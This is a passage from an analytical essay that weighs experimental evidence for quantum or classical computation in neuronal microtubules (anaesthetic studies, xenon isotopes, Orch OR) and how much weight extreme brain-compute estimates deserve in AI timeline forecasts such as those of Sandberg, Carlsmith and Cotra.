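Cancer patients provide some human evidence, because doctors treat them with taxanes such as paclitaxel to stop tumour cells dividing. Khan and colleagues cite a 2015 study of breast cancer surgery, in which patients who had previously received taxanes had a larger rise in blood pressure at incision and needed more opioid painkillers. Heart rate and anaesthetic dose did not differ significantly.

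In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) describes this as slight resistance to anaesthesia. But blood pressure and the need for opioids are better measures of the body's response to injury than of consciousness. Taxanes often damage nerves outside the brain and cause pain, which could explain both differences. The patients also had different illnesses and received different combinations of drugs, and Khan and colleagues agree that this makes firm conclusions difficult.

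Patients remain conscious while taking these drugs. Doctors have used vinblastine for more than 50 years, and China approved epothilone D for advanced breast cancer in 2021. The known side effects of epothilone B include weakness and fatigue. Colchicine, a gout treatment, prevents tubulins from assembling, and people who take it at normal doses stay awake and alert.

This is weak evidence against Orch OR. Paclitaxel, vinblastine and colchicine mostly stay out of the brain, and a tolerable dose of any of them probably leaves most neuronal microtubules intact. Orch OR's supporters could also say that a stabilised microtubule can still hold quantum states. But if brain-penetrating drugs can bind to tubulin without an obvious effect on awareness, supporters need to explain why an anaesthetic that binds weakly should abolish it.

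### Xenon isotopes

Xenon is a gas that doctors can use as an anaesthetic. Its isotopes differ in the number of neutrons in the nucleus and have almost identical chemistry, but some have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus act like a tiny magnet. In 2018, Li, Lu and colleagues gave four isotopes to four groups of mice and estimated the concentration at which half would fail to turn over within 10 seconds. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, give the results:

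| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration for half the mice |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 105% ± 7 |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 99% ± 5 |
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 70% ± 4 |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 72% ± 5 |

The isotopes with spin were about 30% less potent. Mass does not seem to explain the difference, because the large change occurs between xenon-131 and xenon-132, which differ in mass by less than 1%, while xenon-132 and xenon-134 have similar effects. A gas mixture can't be 105% xenon at normal pressure, and mice need oxygen, so the two highest values must be extrapolations unless the experimenters raised the pressure.

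Six years later, Neven, Zalcman and colleagues (2024) still qualified the difference with "if confirmed" in *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*. An independent replication would be valuable because this is the animal result that points most directly to quantum physics. If nuclear spin does change how well xenon works as an anaesthetic, a theory based only on the atom's size and shape is incomplete.

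Smith and colleagues propose another possible explanation, which doesn't depend on microtubules. They suggest that xenon affects a radical pair, two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The spins of these electrons can be briefly entangled, and the chemical reaction that follows depends on their joint state. A nearby nucleus with spin disturbs the electrons magnetically and changes how often each reaction occurs. Some researchers think that migrating birds sense the Earth's magnetic field in a similar way.

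This mechanism is quantum mechanical but performs no quantum computation. The spins affect the rates of a chemical reaction, and the products then behave classically. The NMDA receptor is a protein at synapses that responds to the chemical messenger glutamate. *Magnetic field effects in biology* notes that xenon blocks this receptor by competing with another molecule for a binding site, so the radical-pair explanation could apply to an established target of xenon. *Towards Quantum-Chemical Modeling of the Activity of Anesthetic Compounds* describes related experiments in which anaesthetics changed electron spin signals in fruit flies. With xenon, the change appeared only when oxygen was present, which suggests that ordinary chemistry is involved.

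### Wiest's case for a quantum substrate

Wiest argues that these findings support each other. He begins with a long-standing puzzle called the Meyer–Overton correlation. The more easily an inhaled anaesthetic dissolves in olive oil, the less of it a patient needs, and this holds across chemically very different substances. Half a dose of one anaesthetic plus half a dose of another also works about as well as a full dose of either, even if only one of them has much effect on a particular type of ion channel. Wiest takes this as a sign that all of them act mainly on one target. A 2008 review found that no known ion channel or combination of channels explained the pattern, and it did not rule out microtubules.

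He then cites computer models in which an anaesthetic's effect on tubulin predicts its potency, the rat experiment, and a 2013 study in which a light-sensitive anaesthetic immobilised tadpoles by acting on their microtubules. In his view, anaesthetics bind to many proteins but do noticeable harm only where the cell maintains a delicate quantum state. That would explain how such weak binding can remove consciousness while leaving most other functions intact.

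The puzzle about potency is real, but it is not evidence for microtubules in particular. Many proteins have oily pockets, and a substance that dissolves well in oil should tend to bind well in all of them. Wiest objects that several targets would then need very similar binding properties. They may have them, since the same weak physical forces operate in every such pocket. The computer models of tubulin might work for the same reason, so they would be more convincing if similar models of other proteins failed.

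Wiest relies on MRI experiments that Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez published from 2022 onwards as evidence that the brain supports large quantum states. They set up the scanner to suppress the usual signal from water and found another signal that resembled the brain's electrical response to heartbeats and was related to wakefulness and short-term memory. They concluded that an unknown brain process was entangling the nuclear spins in water. The chemist Warren Warren disputed this interpretation in 2023. Wiest replies that Warren offered no classical explanation of the signal, but the lack of an explanation does not prove entanglement. Each heartbeat moves blood and brain tissue, which can affect an MRI signal, and blood flow changes with sleep. The experiments measured water, so they would not show that microtubules were involved even if the water were entangled.

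Wiest also thinks quantum computing would improve memory. A Hopfield network, a simple model of how neurons store patterns, can reliably hold only about 15 or 20 patterns in 100 neurons, while a proposed quantum version holds exponentially more. However, researchers have since designed classical variants that also have exponential capacity. Wiest describes the memory argument as circumstantial, and none of the experiments he cites shows a microtubule storing and retrieving a pattern.

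He writes that classical microtubule computing is not "particularly plausible or attractive" compared with a quantum model. Someone persuaded by his argument would therefore have no particular reason to accept the totals of 10^27 and 10^28 operations a second, which count classical switches.

### Ordinary explanations

Even if microtubule drugs change how animals respond to isoflurane, they could do so through known mechanisms. A drug that changes transport along microtubules for days or weeks could alter how much of a receptor or chemical messenger each synapse contains, and therefore how much anaesthetic it takes to make the animal unconscious. The drug could also affect breathing, blood flow or the rate at which isoflurane reaches the brain.

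Wiest considers the transport explanation and rejects it. He points to studies in which isoflurane weakens synapses by acting on syntaxin 1A, a protein that helps release chemical messengers, and on mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. Neither effect seems to involve microtubules, which is a reason to doubt that isoflurane stops transport along them. But the animal experiments changed the microtubules with a different drug, epothilone, well before the measurements. Epothilone could alter synapses over several days, and isoflurane could then act on those synapses in the usual way.

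Many other changes to an animal affect its response to anaesthetics. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia evaluation methods in laboratory animals*, a 2026 review, describes isoflurane as acting mainly by strengthening the GABA-A receptor, through which the brain's main inhibitory neurotransmitter quietens neurons. Wiest accepts that this receptor contributes, because mice with defective versions are somewhat resistant to isoflurane. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* (Kanaya, Kuwajima and colleagues, 2025) identifies another target, a channel that releases calcium inside cells.

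Quintana, Morgan and colleagues (2012), in *Altered Anesthetic Sensitivity of Mice Lacking Ndufs4*, note that defects in part of the mitochondria's energy machinery can make worms and children hypersensitive to inhaled anaesthetics. The closest parallel to the rat experiment is in *Microglia facilitate and stabilize the response to general anesthesia*, which reports that mice lose consciousness later and wake earlier after researchers remove their microglia, the brain's immune cells. Few people would conclude from this that consciousness happens in microglia. Microglia influence the neurons around them, and a drug that acts on microtubules could also change the response to anaesthesia by influencing neurons.

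Anaesthetics can also affect microtubules through ordinary biochemistry. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes studies in which anaesthetics caused enzymes to attach more phosphate to tau, a protein that helps hold microtubules together. In one experiment on mice, the increase was present an hour after anaesthesia and gone by the next day. Microtubules could therefore differ between waking and anaesthetised animals without that difference causing the loss of consciousness.

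An experiment that favoured a quantum explanation would have to connect the optical measurements to behaviour. For example, Wiest's group suggests looking for a signal from microtubule vibrations in living animals and checking whether it weakens under anaesthesia. Ma and Wang want several laboratories to register such studies in advance and publish negative results too. They also want the effect on microtubules to increase with the dose and to match the potency of each anaesthetic. The experiments so far address different parts of the question, and none of them tests whether microtubules compute:

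| Result | Do quantum effects exist? | Do they last? | Do they compute? | Do they affect behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical resonances and oscillations | Classical physics could explain them | Unknown | No evidence | Possible effect on cultured neurons, in need of independent replication |
| Energy migration | Yes, as in ordinary photochemistry; coherence is unproven | Energy moves for a few nanoseconds | No evidence | No evidence; Kalra and colleagues doubt that biology uses it |
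| Ultraviolet superradiance | Probably, though lower heat losses could also raise the yield | Superradiance makes the excitation escape sooner | No evidence | No evidence |
| Delayed luminescence | Unclear | The energy does; nobody has shown that the phase does | No evidence | No evidence |
| Epothilone B in rats | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Possibly a drug effect, but tolerance may explain much of the delay |
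| Microtubule drugs in mice | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | The drugs change sensitivity to isoflurane, in both directions |
| Taxanes in surgical patients | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Unclear; nerve damage could explain the differences |
| Xenon isotopes in mice | Yes, if others confirm the result, but not necessarily in microtubules | Unknown | No evidence | Yes, if others confirm the result |

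## How forecasters and researchers have treated the extreme estimates

Forecasters who knew about the microtubule figures have generally mentioned them but based their calculations on something else. Most of these forecasts predate the recent experiments on energy transfer, superradiance and anaesthetised rodents. The forecasters relied on earlier theoretical arguments and on what neuroscientists told them.

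### The ratings in the 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote their roadmap for brain emulation after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They list Tuszynski's 10^28 in a table of earlier estimates but give it no particular weight. They also rate how likely an emulation is to need various features that simple models of neurons leave out. They call these ratings informal and attach no percentages.

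| Rating | Features an emulation might need |
|---|---|
| Very likely | Short-term changes in synapses; undiscovered chemical messengers; undiscovered ion channels |
| Likely | The spinal cord |
| Somewhat likely | Chemicals that spread between cells; the body's chemistry; growth of new cells and connections |
| Possible | Glia; electric fields that act on neighbouring neurons |
| Very unlikely | The brain's exact activity at the moment of scanning; quantum computation; analogue computation; true randomness |

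Sandberg and Bostrom add that quantum computation would be a "profound" problem if an emulation needed it. No scanning method conceived at the time could capture the quantum states, and only a quantum computer could run the emulation. The scanning problem matters to someone who wants to copy a particular person's brain. AI developers don't have to scan anyone, so their only remaining problem would be the need for a quantum computer.

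Tuszynski counted tubulins as ordinary switches to get the figure of 10^28, so the rating for quantum computation does not apply to it. Sandberg and Bostrom never rated classical computing in microtubules, but their objection about brain size suggests they doubted that too.

They also explicitly assume that brain activity is computable, or that any part that isn't computable has no effect on behaviour. Penrose would reject this assumption. They think attempts at emulation could test it. If emulations kept failing and nobody could find another explanation, the failures would be some evidence that brains do something an ordinary computer cannot.

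In an informal poll at the workshop on how much detail an emulation would need, the consensus ranged from spiking neurons to the concentrations of small molecules, which require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s in Sandberg and Bostrom's table. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others suggested that early emulations might have to include the states or locations of protein complexes for some elements, but expected later emulations to manage mostly without this detail. Including it for the entire brain would take 10^27 to 10^30 FLOP/s. A few people at the workshop therefore took seriously a level of detail that would require as much compute as Hameroff's total, for reasons unrelated to computation in microtubules.

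### Sandberg's random draw

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) uses the roadmap to forecast when brain emulation might arrive. A Monte Carlo model repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs to show how uncertain the result is. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg's model picks a level of detail for the emulation, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future trend in computer prices, and dates for progress in scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrives in a run when the hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

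The model draws the level of detail at random from a distribution centred on detailed models of the brain's electrical activity, with a variance of one level. If that distribution is a bell curve centred on the level that requires 10^22 FLOP/s, and the model rounds each draw to the nearest level, about 87% of runs would fall within the range that the workshop favoured and about 0.6% would need 10^27 FLOP/s or more. Moving the centre half a level deeper would raise the 0.6% share to about 2%. The model has practically no chance of drawing the quantum computing level, which is six levels from the centre.

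The upper tail is thin because Sandberg chose a bell curve, not because of any evidence about microtubules. He describes his inputs as his own guesses and says readers should take the predictions "with a great deal of salt".

In 20% of the runs, computers never became good enough for emulation. Extreme requirements can explain only a few of these failures, because few runs drew them. The rest must come mainly from price trends that level off too soon. On the median trend, 10^27 instructions a second would cost little more than a dollar in 2100, but on the slowest 5% of trends, $1 billion would buy only about 10^24 instructions a second. When Sandberg used an older set of price data, the failure rate rose to 51%.

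The median arrival date, 2064, covers only the runs in which emulation succeeds. Runs with impossibly high requirements drop out instead of pushing the median later, so the date alone does not show the upper tail. Sandberg also leaves out the possibility that brains are not computable, because he thinks nobody can estimate its probability.

Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than "10^27 MIPS". MIPS means millions of instructions per second, so the threshold is 10^33 instructions a second and is not a judgment on Hameroff's 10^27. Sandberg also describes the threshold as roughly the level of detail that includes proteins, but that level requires only 10^26 FLOP/s in the 2008 table, so one of his two descriptions of the threshold seems to be a mistake.

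### Carlsmith's range and probabilities

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance. He gives most weight to an estimate based on the number of synapses, with allowances for learning and other kinds of signalling, which yields a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He finds the reasons to think this range is too high stronger than the reasons to think it is too low.

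Another method starts with the computation needed to do the job of one part of the brain, where a computer can already do that job, and scales it up to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate for the retina, 10^9 calculations a second, becomes 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain, depending on whether one scales by weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up from more recent neural networks that predict the retina's spikes gives much higher totals, between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats these totals as weak evidence that his main range is too low, because the networks may use far more computation than the retina's task requires, and they cover only a narrow range of images.

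Carlsmith also looks at the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. An efficient image classifier needs about 10^9 FLOPs per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, roughly the rate at which people can recognise images. The classifier does only a small part of what the visual cortex does, so he has to guess the fraction. To get a total well above 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, he would have to assume that reproducing 1% of the primary visual cortex takes about a thousand times as much computation as the classifier.

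The same comparison shows how much more computation the microtubule estimates imply. The primary visual cortex contains perhaps 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons. If matching the brain took 10^27 FLOP/s, spread evenly over its neurons, matching 1% of this area would take between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP/s, at least 3 trillion times as much as the classifier uses. The comparison can't rule out such a high figure, since nobody knows everything the visual cortex does, but a proponent would have to explain what the extra computation contributes to seeing.

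The other two methods use the energy cost of erasing information, which suggests an upper bound near 10^21 FLOP/s, and the brain's communication capacity, which Carlsmith discusses only briefly. His overall judgement has two parts:

- It is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain.
- The probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required is below 10%.

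Carlsmith points out that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is enough than that it is required. One machine that performed the brain's tasks with 10^15 would show that 10^15 is enough, but showing that 10^21 is required would mean ruling out every design that uses less.

He doesn't give a separate probability that the brain's tasks require more than 10^27 FLOP/s, but it must also be below 10%, because any requirement above 10^27 is also above 10^21. He describes all of these numbers as subjective levels of confidence that readers should treat as tentative, and says that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

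### What Carlsmith leaves out

In an endnote, Carlsmith names quantum dynamics and classical dynamics in microtubules among the possible signalling mechanisms he doesn't discuss. For the classical version, he cites Cantero and colleagues' 2018 work on electrical oscillations in microtubule bundles. For the quantum version, he cites Penrose and Hameroff among its supporters, and refers readers to Tegmark and to Litt and colleagues, who argue against it. His range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s therefore doesn't allow for either kind of microtubule computing.

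These two critiques are enough to explain why Carlsmith set the quantum proposals aside, but they are older than the 2014 version of Orch OR and have little bearing on ordinary switching.

Some of the people he interviewed gave reasons to doubt that neurons do a huge amount of hidden computing of any kind. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked on AI at OpenAI, told Open Philanthropy that this was theoretically possible but very implausible. Neurons don't differ much between species, and he found it hard to believe that simple animals with very few neurons do large amounts of computing inside each one. Someone who thinks they do would need to explain when this ability evolved. Adam Marblestone, one of the organisation's advisers, argued that genes have to build working circuits from fairly simple instructions, which would be difficult if the position of every molecule mattered.

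The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that a model can ignore individual molecules if they settle into balance with their surroundings so quickly that a single average can replace them. If the tubulins in a short stretch of microtubule settled long before the neuron next fired, a computer could track one number for that stretch instead of millions of switches. Kording added that researchers disagree about how large a region they can average this way, and that those who expect the averages to work have shown little evidence for it.

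Other interviewees were more cautious about simplifying. Erik De Schutter, who builds detailed models of neurons, said that evolution works by adding complexity, and that overlapping mechanisms keep a cell functioning when a mutation disables one of them. Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, prefers to use the most conservative estimate of the computing power needed until someone shows that a simpler model is enough.

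The worm C. elegans has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations. Marblestone didn't consider this a good argument for special computation inside the neurons. The map doesn't include the strengths of the connections or the properties of each cell, and finding the right values is very difficult. Larson likewise attributed the slow progress partly to the difficulty of measuring what the worm's nervous system does.

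### Which experts the forecasters asked

Carlsmith says he made no rigorous attempt to find a representative sample of experts. He spoke to people with relevant expertise who were willing to talk. Some were recommended by other interviewees or connected with his professional circle. He thinks this selection may have favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. He also notes that Kaplan, Christiano and Dario Amodei, whose arguments influenced parts of his report, all worked at OpenAI, so their agreement may partly reflect conversations with one another.

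The experts he names include Chris Eliasmith, who co-wrote the 2006 critique of quantum brain theories with Litt, but not Hameroff, Penrose or Tuszynski. Sandberg and Bostrom also don't include any of the three among the workshop participants they thank. The people best placed to defend microtubule computing had no chance to answer the experts' arguments, though that doesn't make those arguments wrong.

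The groups also overlap. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* to update the roadmap, and they thank Sandberg, Marblestone and Kording, all of whom Carlsmith had consulted. Another contributor, Ken Hayworth, had attended the 2007 workshop. According to its project page, the report had 41 expert contributors and covers five species from worms to humans. Its main subjects are recording neurons' activity, mapping their connections and simulating them. If these specialists share a mistaken assumption about what happens inside neurons, agreement between the 2008, 2020 and 2025 reports won't reveal it.

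### Cotra's forecast and what replaced it

Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work in a 2020 draft report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She compared the training required with several biological processes, which she called anchors.

One of Cotra's anchors is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, this comes to 10^24 FLOPs. Her highest anchor is all the computation nervous systems have performed over evolution, about 10^41 FLOPs. She spread her probability over these two and several in between, and kept some for the possibility that even the highest was too low.

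A brain that performed 10^27 FLOP/s would perform 10^36 FLOPs in 30 years, still less than Cotra's evolution anchor. Her distribution therefore already extended beyond the lifetime compute implied by microtubule switching. It extended that far because developers might have to repeat evolution's long search for a good design, not because she expected neurons to contain powerful computers. A forecaster who accepted Hameroff's count would also have to raise the evolution anchor, since the nerve cells of earlier animals contained microtubules too.

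In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She now thought that AI could be transformative by automating research, even if it could not do everything people do. She also thought that training on relatively short tasks was more likely to be enough. Her main reasons did not include a new estimate of the brain's computing power.

Brain-based forecasts are now mostly of historical interest. Many forecasts from 2025 and 2026 instead extend trends in measurements of AI systems, such as the length of the tasks they can complete about half the time, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. Brain compute does not appear in this calculation, so changing the estimate from 10^15 to 10^27 FLOP/s has no direct effect on the predicted date. To dispute such a forecast, someone who believes in microtubule computing would have to argue that the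 trend will stop at some ability that depends on microtubules, and say which ability that is.

### Hameroff's challenge to Kurzweil

Hameroff argues that computing inside neurons puts the target for AI much further away than forecasters such as Kurzweil, who counted operations at synapses, assumed.

Kurzweil answered the quantum version of this argument in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. If brains do compute with quantum states, he wrote, then such computing is possible, and nothing suggests that only living things can do it, so engineers could build machines that use the same process. Hameroff seems to have considered something similar. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, his 1987 book discusses emulating minds with quantum cellular automata, based on the microtubule network that he thought was responsible for consciousness.

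Kurzweil's answer shows that quantum computing in the brain would not make human-level AI impossible, but AI could still arrive late because engineers would first have to learn how the brain's version works and then reproduce it. If Penrose's theory is right, their task would be even harder, since a standard quantum computer can't perform the non-computable step he proposes.

For the classical version, the delay depends on the price of computing. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that each extra order of magnitude in required computing postpones emulation by about five years. Kurzweil's figure for the brain was 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, and 10^27 is nearly 11 orders of magnitude higher, so the delay would be a little over 50 years. This assumes that prices keep falling at the same rate throughout and that a machine must reproduce every switch.

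### Expert opinion on the microtubule claims

Sandberg and Bostrom write that "practically all neuroscientists" believe neural activity occurs on a classical scale, but they don't cite a survey. Hameroff agrees that his view is unusual, writing in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’* that most theories treat activity at membranes and synapses as the basis of consciousness.

Neither the 2007 poll nor Carlsmith's interviews quantify this general impression as a probability. In the poll, workshop participants answered a question about the level of detail needed to emulate a brain, not about whether microtubules compute. Carlsmith's interviewees gave arguments and intuitions about many mechanisms, and he combined these into his own probabilities instead of counting how many interviewees held each view.

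A survey of consciousness researchers could also easily measure the wrong thing, since someone can support a quantum theory of consciousness without holding any view about task performance. Another researcher might reject Orch OR but believe that proteins inside neurons do a great deal of ordinary computing. To be useful to an AI forecaster, a survey would have to include a question about the probability that matching human performance requires more than a stated number of FLOP/s, and separate questions about quantum and non-computable processes.

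## How much weight the extreme estimates deserve in an AI forecast

Without such a survey, forecasters have to choose their own weight for the extreme estimates. They need to estimate the probability that matching human task performance requires 10^27 FLOP/s or more, and this can be much lower than the probability that microtubules compute.

### Three conditions that must all hold

Microtubules would make the requirement that high only if three things were true:

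- Tubulins process information at roughly the claimed rate, 10^27 to 10^28 changes of state a second.
- This processing helps the brain perform tasks.
- No much cheaper method performs the tasks equally well.

A forecaster gets the probability of all three by multiplying the probability that tubulins process information this fast, the probability that the processing helps if they do, and the probability that nothing using less compute works if it does help. The numbers below are illustrative, not published estimates.

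| Condition | Sceptic | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Tubulins process information at the claimed rate | 0.1% | 50% |
| The processing helps with tasks, if it exists | 10% | 80% |
| Nothing much cheaper works, if the processing helps | 1% | 25% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 10% |

Sceptics doubt the switching rate because one ATP molecule would have to power about five million switches, and they doubt that the switching is useful because so few bits enter and leave a neuron. A defender could reply that cells may have found a way to switch that loses almost no energy, and that microtubules may influence when neurons fire. The condition that no method using less computation would work is harder to defend, because it concerns every possible design for a computer. No experiment on microtubules could establish it, so even someone certain that microtubules help people think should give it a probability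 well below 100%.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong result if a forecaster judges each condition separately instead of assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose experimenters found tubulins storing and updating information 10^27 times a second. Evolution seldom maintains anything so elaborate without a benefit, so the processing would be much more likely to help with tasks. The discovery would also show that neuroscientists had badly misunderstood neurons, which would weaken their reasons for expecting a substitute that needs far less compute. If the sceptic raised the other two probabilities to 50% and 10%, the product would be 0.005%, fifty times the original figure.

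Meeting one condition can also make another less likely to hold. Switches in a warm, noisy cell would probably need a lot of redundancy to do anything useful, and a computer can often replace a redundant process with one that takes much less computation.

The requirement could also reach 10^27 for other reasons, for example if developers could build human-level AI only by emulating the brain's proteins. But that too would require every method that uses less compute to fail.

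### What a tail does to the forecast

Suppose a forecaster represents the FLOP/s needed to match the brain with a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10^15 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. About 68% of the probability then lies between 10^13 and 10^17. She now moves a small share of the probability, called the tail weight, to a single point at 10^28.

Half of all the probability must lie below the median. With a tail weight of 1%, the bell curve contains 99% of the probability, so the new median is the point with 50/99 of the curve below it. This is about 0.03 orders of magnitude above the original median, an increase of 6%. With a tail weight of 10%, the median rises by about 0.3 orders of magnitude and nearly doubles.

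| Tail weight | Median | 90th percentile | Arithmetic mean | Chance that 10^18 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^15 | 10^17.6 | 4 × 10^19 | 93% |
| 1% | 10^15.03 | 10^17.7 | 10^26 | 92% |
| 10% | 10^15.3 | At the edge of the tail | 10^27 | 84% |

If the tail's weight is exactly 10%, the bell curve contains 90% of the probability, so the 90th percentile is at the very end of the curve. Any larger tail weight would put the 90th percentile at 10^28.

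The arithmetic mean, by contrast, is 40,000 times the median even without a tail, because a few very high values dominate it. Adding a 1% weight at 10^28 contributes 0.01 × 10^28 = 10^26, far more than the rest of the distribution combined. A tail weight of four in a billion would double the mean, and the sceptic's weight of one in a million would raise it to 10^22.

A forecaster should report the median rather than the mean, along with the chance that various amounts of compute are enough and, as a separate number, the tail weight. The mean would be the right summary for someone who had promised to pay for however much compute the job needed, but no AI developer has done that. If 10^18 FLOP/s were not enough, developers would try another method or give up long before they bought 10^28.

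The effect on dates is small. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's rule of about five years per order of magnitude, a 1% tail delays the median date by six or seven weeks and a 10% tail delays it by about 17 months.

A point at 10^28 FLOP/s is also a poor way to express general uncertainty. The bell curve puts only 0.13% of its probability above 10^21 FLOP/s, whereas Carlsmith would allow up to 10%. Someone who worries that synapses are more complicated than they look should widen the curve instead, because that added complexity would suggest 10^19 or 10^22 FLOP/s and is unrelated to microtubules.

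### The electricity for 10^28 FLOP/s

TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists KAIROS as the most energy-efficient supercomputer, at 73.28 billion FLOP/s per watt. At that efficiency, 10^28 FLOP/s would take 1.4 × 10^17 watts, about 80% of the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

That benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, which are more precise than AI usually needs. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, achieves 60.9 billion FLOP/s per watt on it, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). IT-Online reports that El Capitan runs 9.2 times as fast on a benchmark that allows less precise arithmetic. If it draws the same power on both, it performs about 560 billion of the cheaper operations a second per watt:

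10^28 FLOP/s / (5.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s per watt) ≈ 1.8 × 10^16 watts

The world used 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to figures from the think tank Ember reported in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). That is an average of 3.6 × 10^12 watts. A single machine running at 10^28 FLOP/s would need about 5,000 times as much. Chips with even less precise arithmetic might use a tenth of the power, but the machine would still need about 500 times the world's electricity. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need 1.8 kilowatts, less than many electric kettles use.

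Better chips could greatly reduce the power needed. If each operation erased only 8 bits, the Landauer limit would allow 10^28 FLOP/s on about 240 megawatts. But to run one such machine on 1% of today's electricity, engineers would have to make computers 500,000 times more efficient. That would take 19 doublings, or about 47 years if efficiency doubled every two and a half years. Training the system would require far more computation than running it.

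Recent growth in AI computing doesn't offer a dependable shortcut to the highest estimates. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, reports that effective computing for training grew 10.7-fold a year, a rate that would cover the 13 orders of magnitude between 10^15 and 10^28 in less than 13 years. A factor of 3.6 came from more physical computing, partly because companies spent more, and they can't keep multiplying their spending for long. The other factor of 3 came from better algorithms, which achieve the same performance with fewer operations. That is evidence against the highest estimates, and it doesn't help anyone reach them.

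The exact position of the tail therefore hardly matters for a forecast that covers the next few decades. Even 10^26 FLOP/s would need 50 times the world's electricity at El Capitan's efficiency. In practice, a 1% weight at 10^26, 10^28 or 10^30 means a 1% chance that human-level AI will not come from building more and better computers of the present kind. AI might still arrive through some very different technology, but we can't use a trend in FLOP/s to predict when.

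Many forecasts already give some probability to transformative AI arriving late or never. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review of the debate over Cotra's report, she gave almost an 80% chance of transformative AI by 2100, which leaves slightly more than 20% for later or never. A forecaster who starts with her distribution should check whether that share already accounts for the microtubule estimates before adding to it.

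### Non-computable thought has no place on the curve

If Penrose is right, no number of FLOP/s is enough, so his hypothesis needs its own branch in the forecast. A forecaster might assign 1% to "no ordinary computer can match the brain", 1% to "it takes 10^27 FLOP/s or more" and 98% to the bell curve. She can still calculate the median and other percentiles by treating the non-computable branch as higher than every number, but she can't calculate a mean.

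This branch has its own three conditions: the brain uses a non-computable process, that process affects how well people perform tasks, and no computable method could do those tasks equally well. The last condition is again hard to meet, because even if a person understands a proof in a way no machine can, a machine might find a correct proof by other means.

The possibility that the brain does quantum computing would need a third branch, with an estimate in qubits and quantum operations if one could be made. Keeping the branches separate also prevents evidence for quantum states in microtubules from adding weight to the 10^28 estimate, which comes from counting classical switches.

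### Allowing for mistakes in the argument

The sceptic's figure of one in a million is too low even if the sceptic is right about nearly everything. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why with the case of a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then:

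P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Such mistakes are common. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Physicists once calculated that the risk of a particle collider in New York destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. The calculation had about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the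 reasoning after the collider had been running for five years. They closed it and found that the risk was even lower.

Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those in the background theory, in the model that applies it, and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin used heat flow to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth from inside. Tegmark's decoherence estimate had a mistake in the model, where he used the wrong superposition for Orch OR, and another in the calculation, where he used a diameter instead of a radius.

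For the case against 10^27 FLOP/s, a forecaster might be 99.9% confident in the physics, 95% confident in the models of neurons and 99% confident in the arithmetic. Multiplying these gives a 94% chance that the whole argument is sound. If it fails, suppose there is a 2% chance that matching the brain really takes 10^27 FLOP/s or more:

0.000001 × 0.94 + 0.02 × 0.06 ≈ 0.0012

The tail weight is then about 0.1%, which is 1,200 times the sceptic's original figure. These inputs are also illustrative. The 2% is the hardest to choose and should stay low, because a failed argument against the tail is not an argument for it. Correcting Tegmark's diameter, for instance, shortened his decoherence time, which was bad for Orch OR.

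If three independent arguments each have a 6% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is only about 0.02%. The limits on brain compute from energy and from nerve signals depend on different facts, so a mistake in one need not affect the other. But a forecaster shouldn't treat them as fully independent, since she may have learned both from the same small group of researchers.

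### Combining experts who disagree

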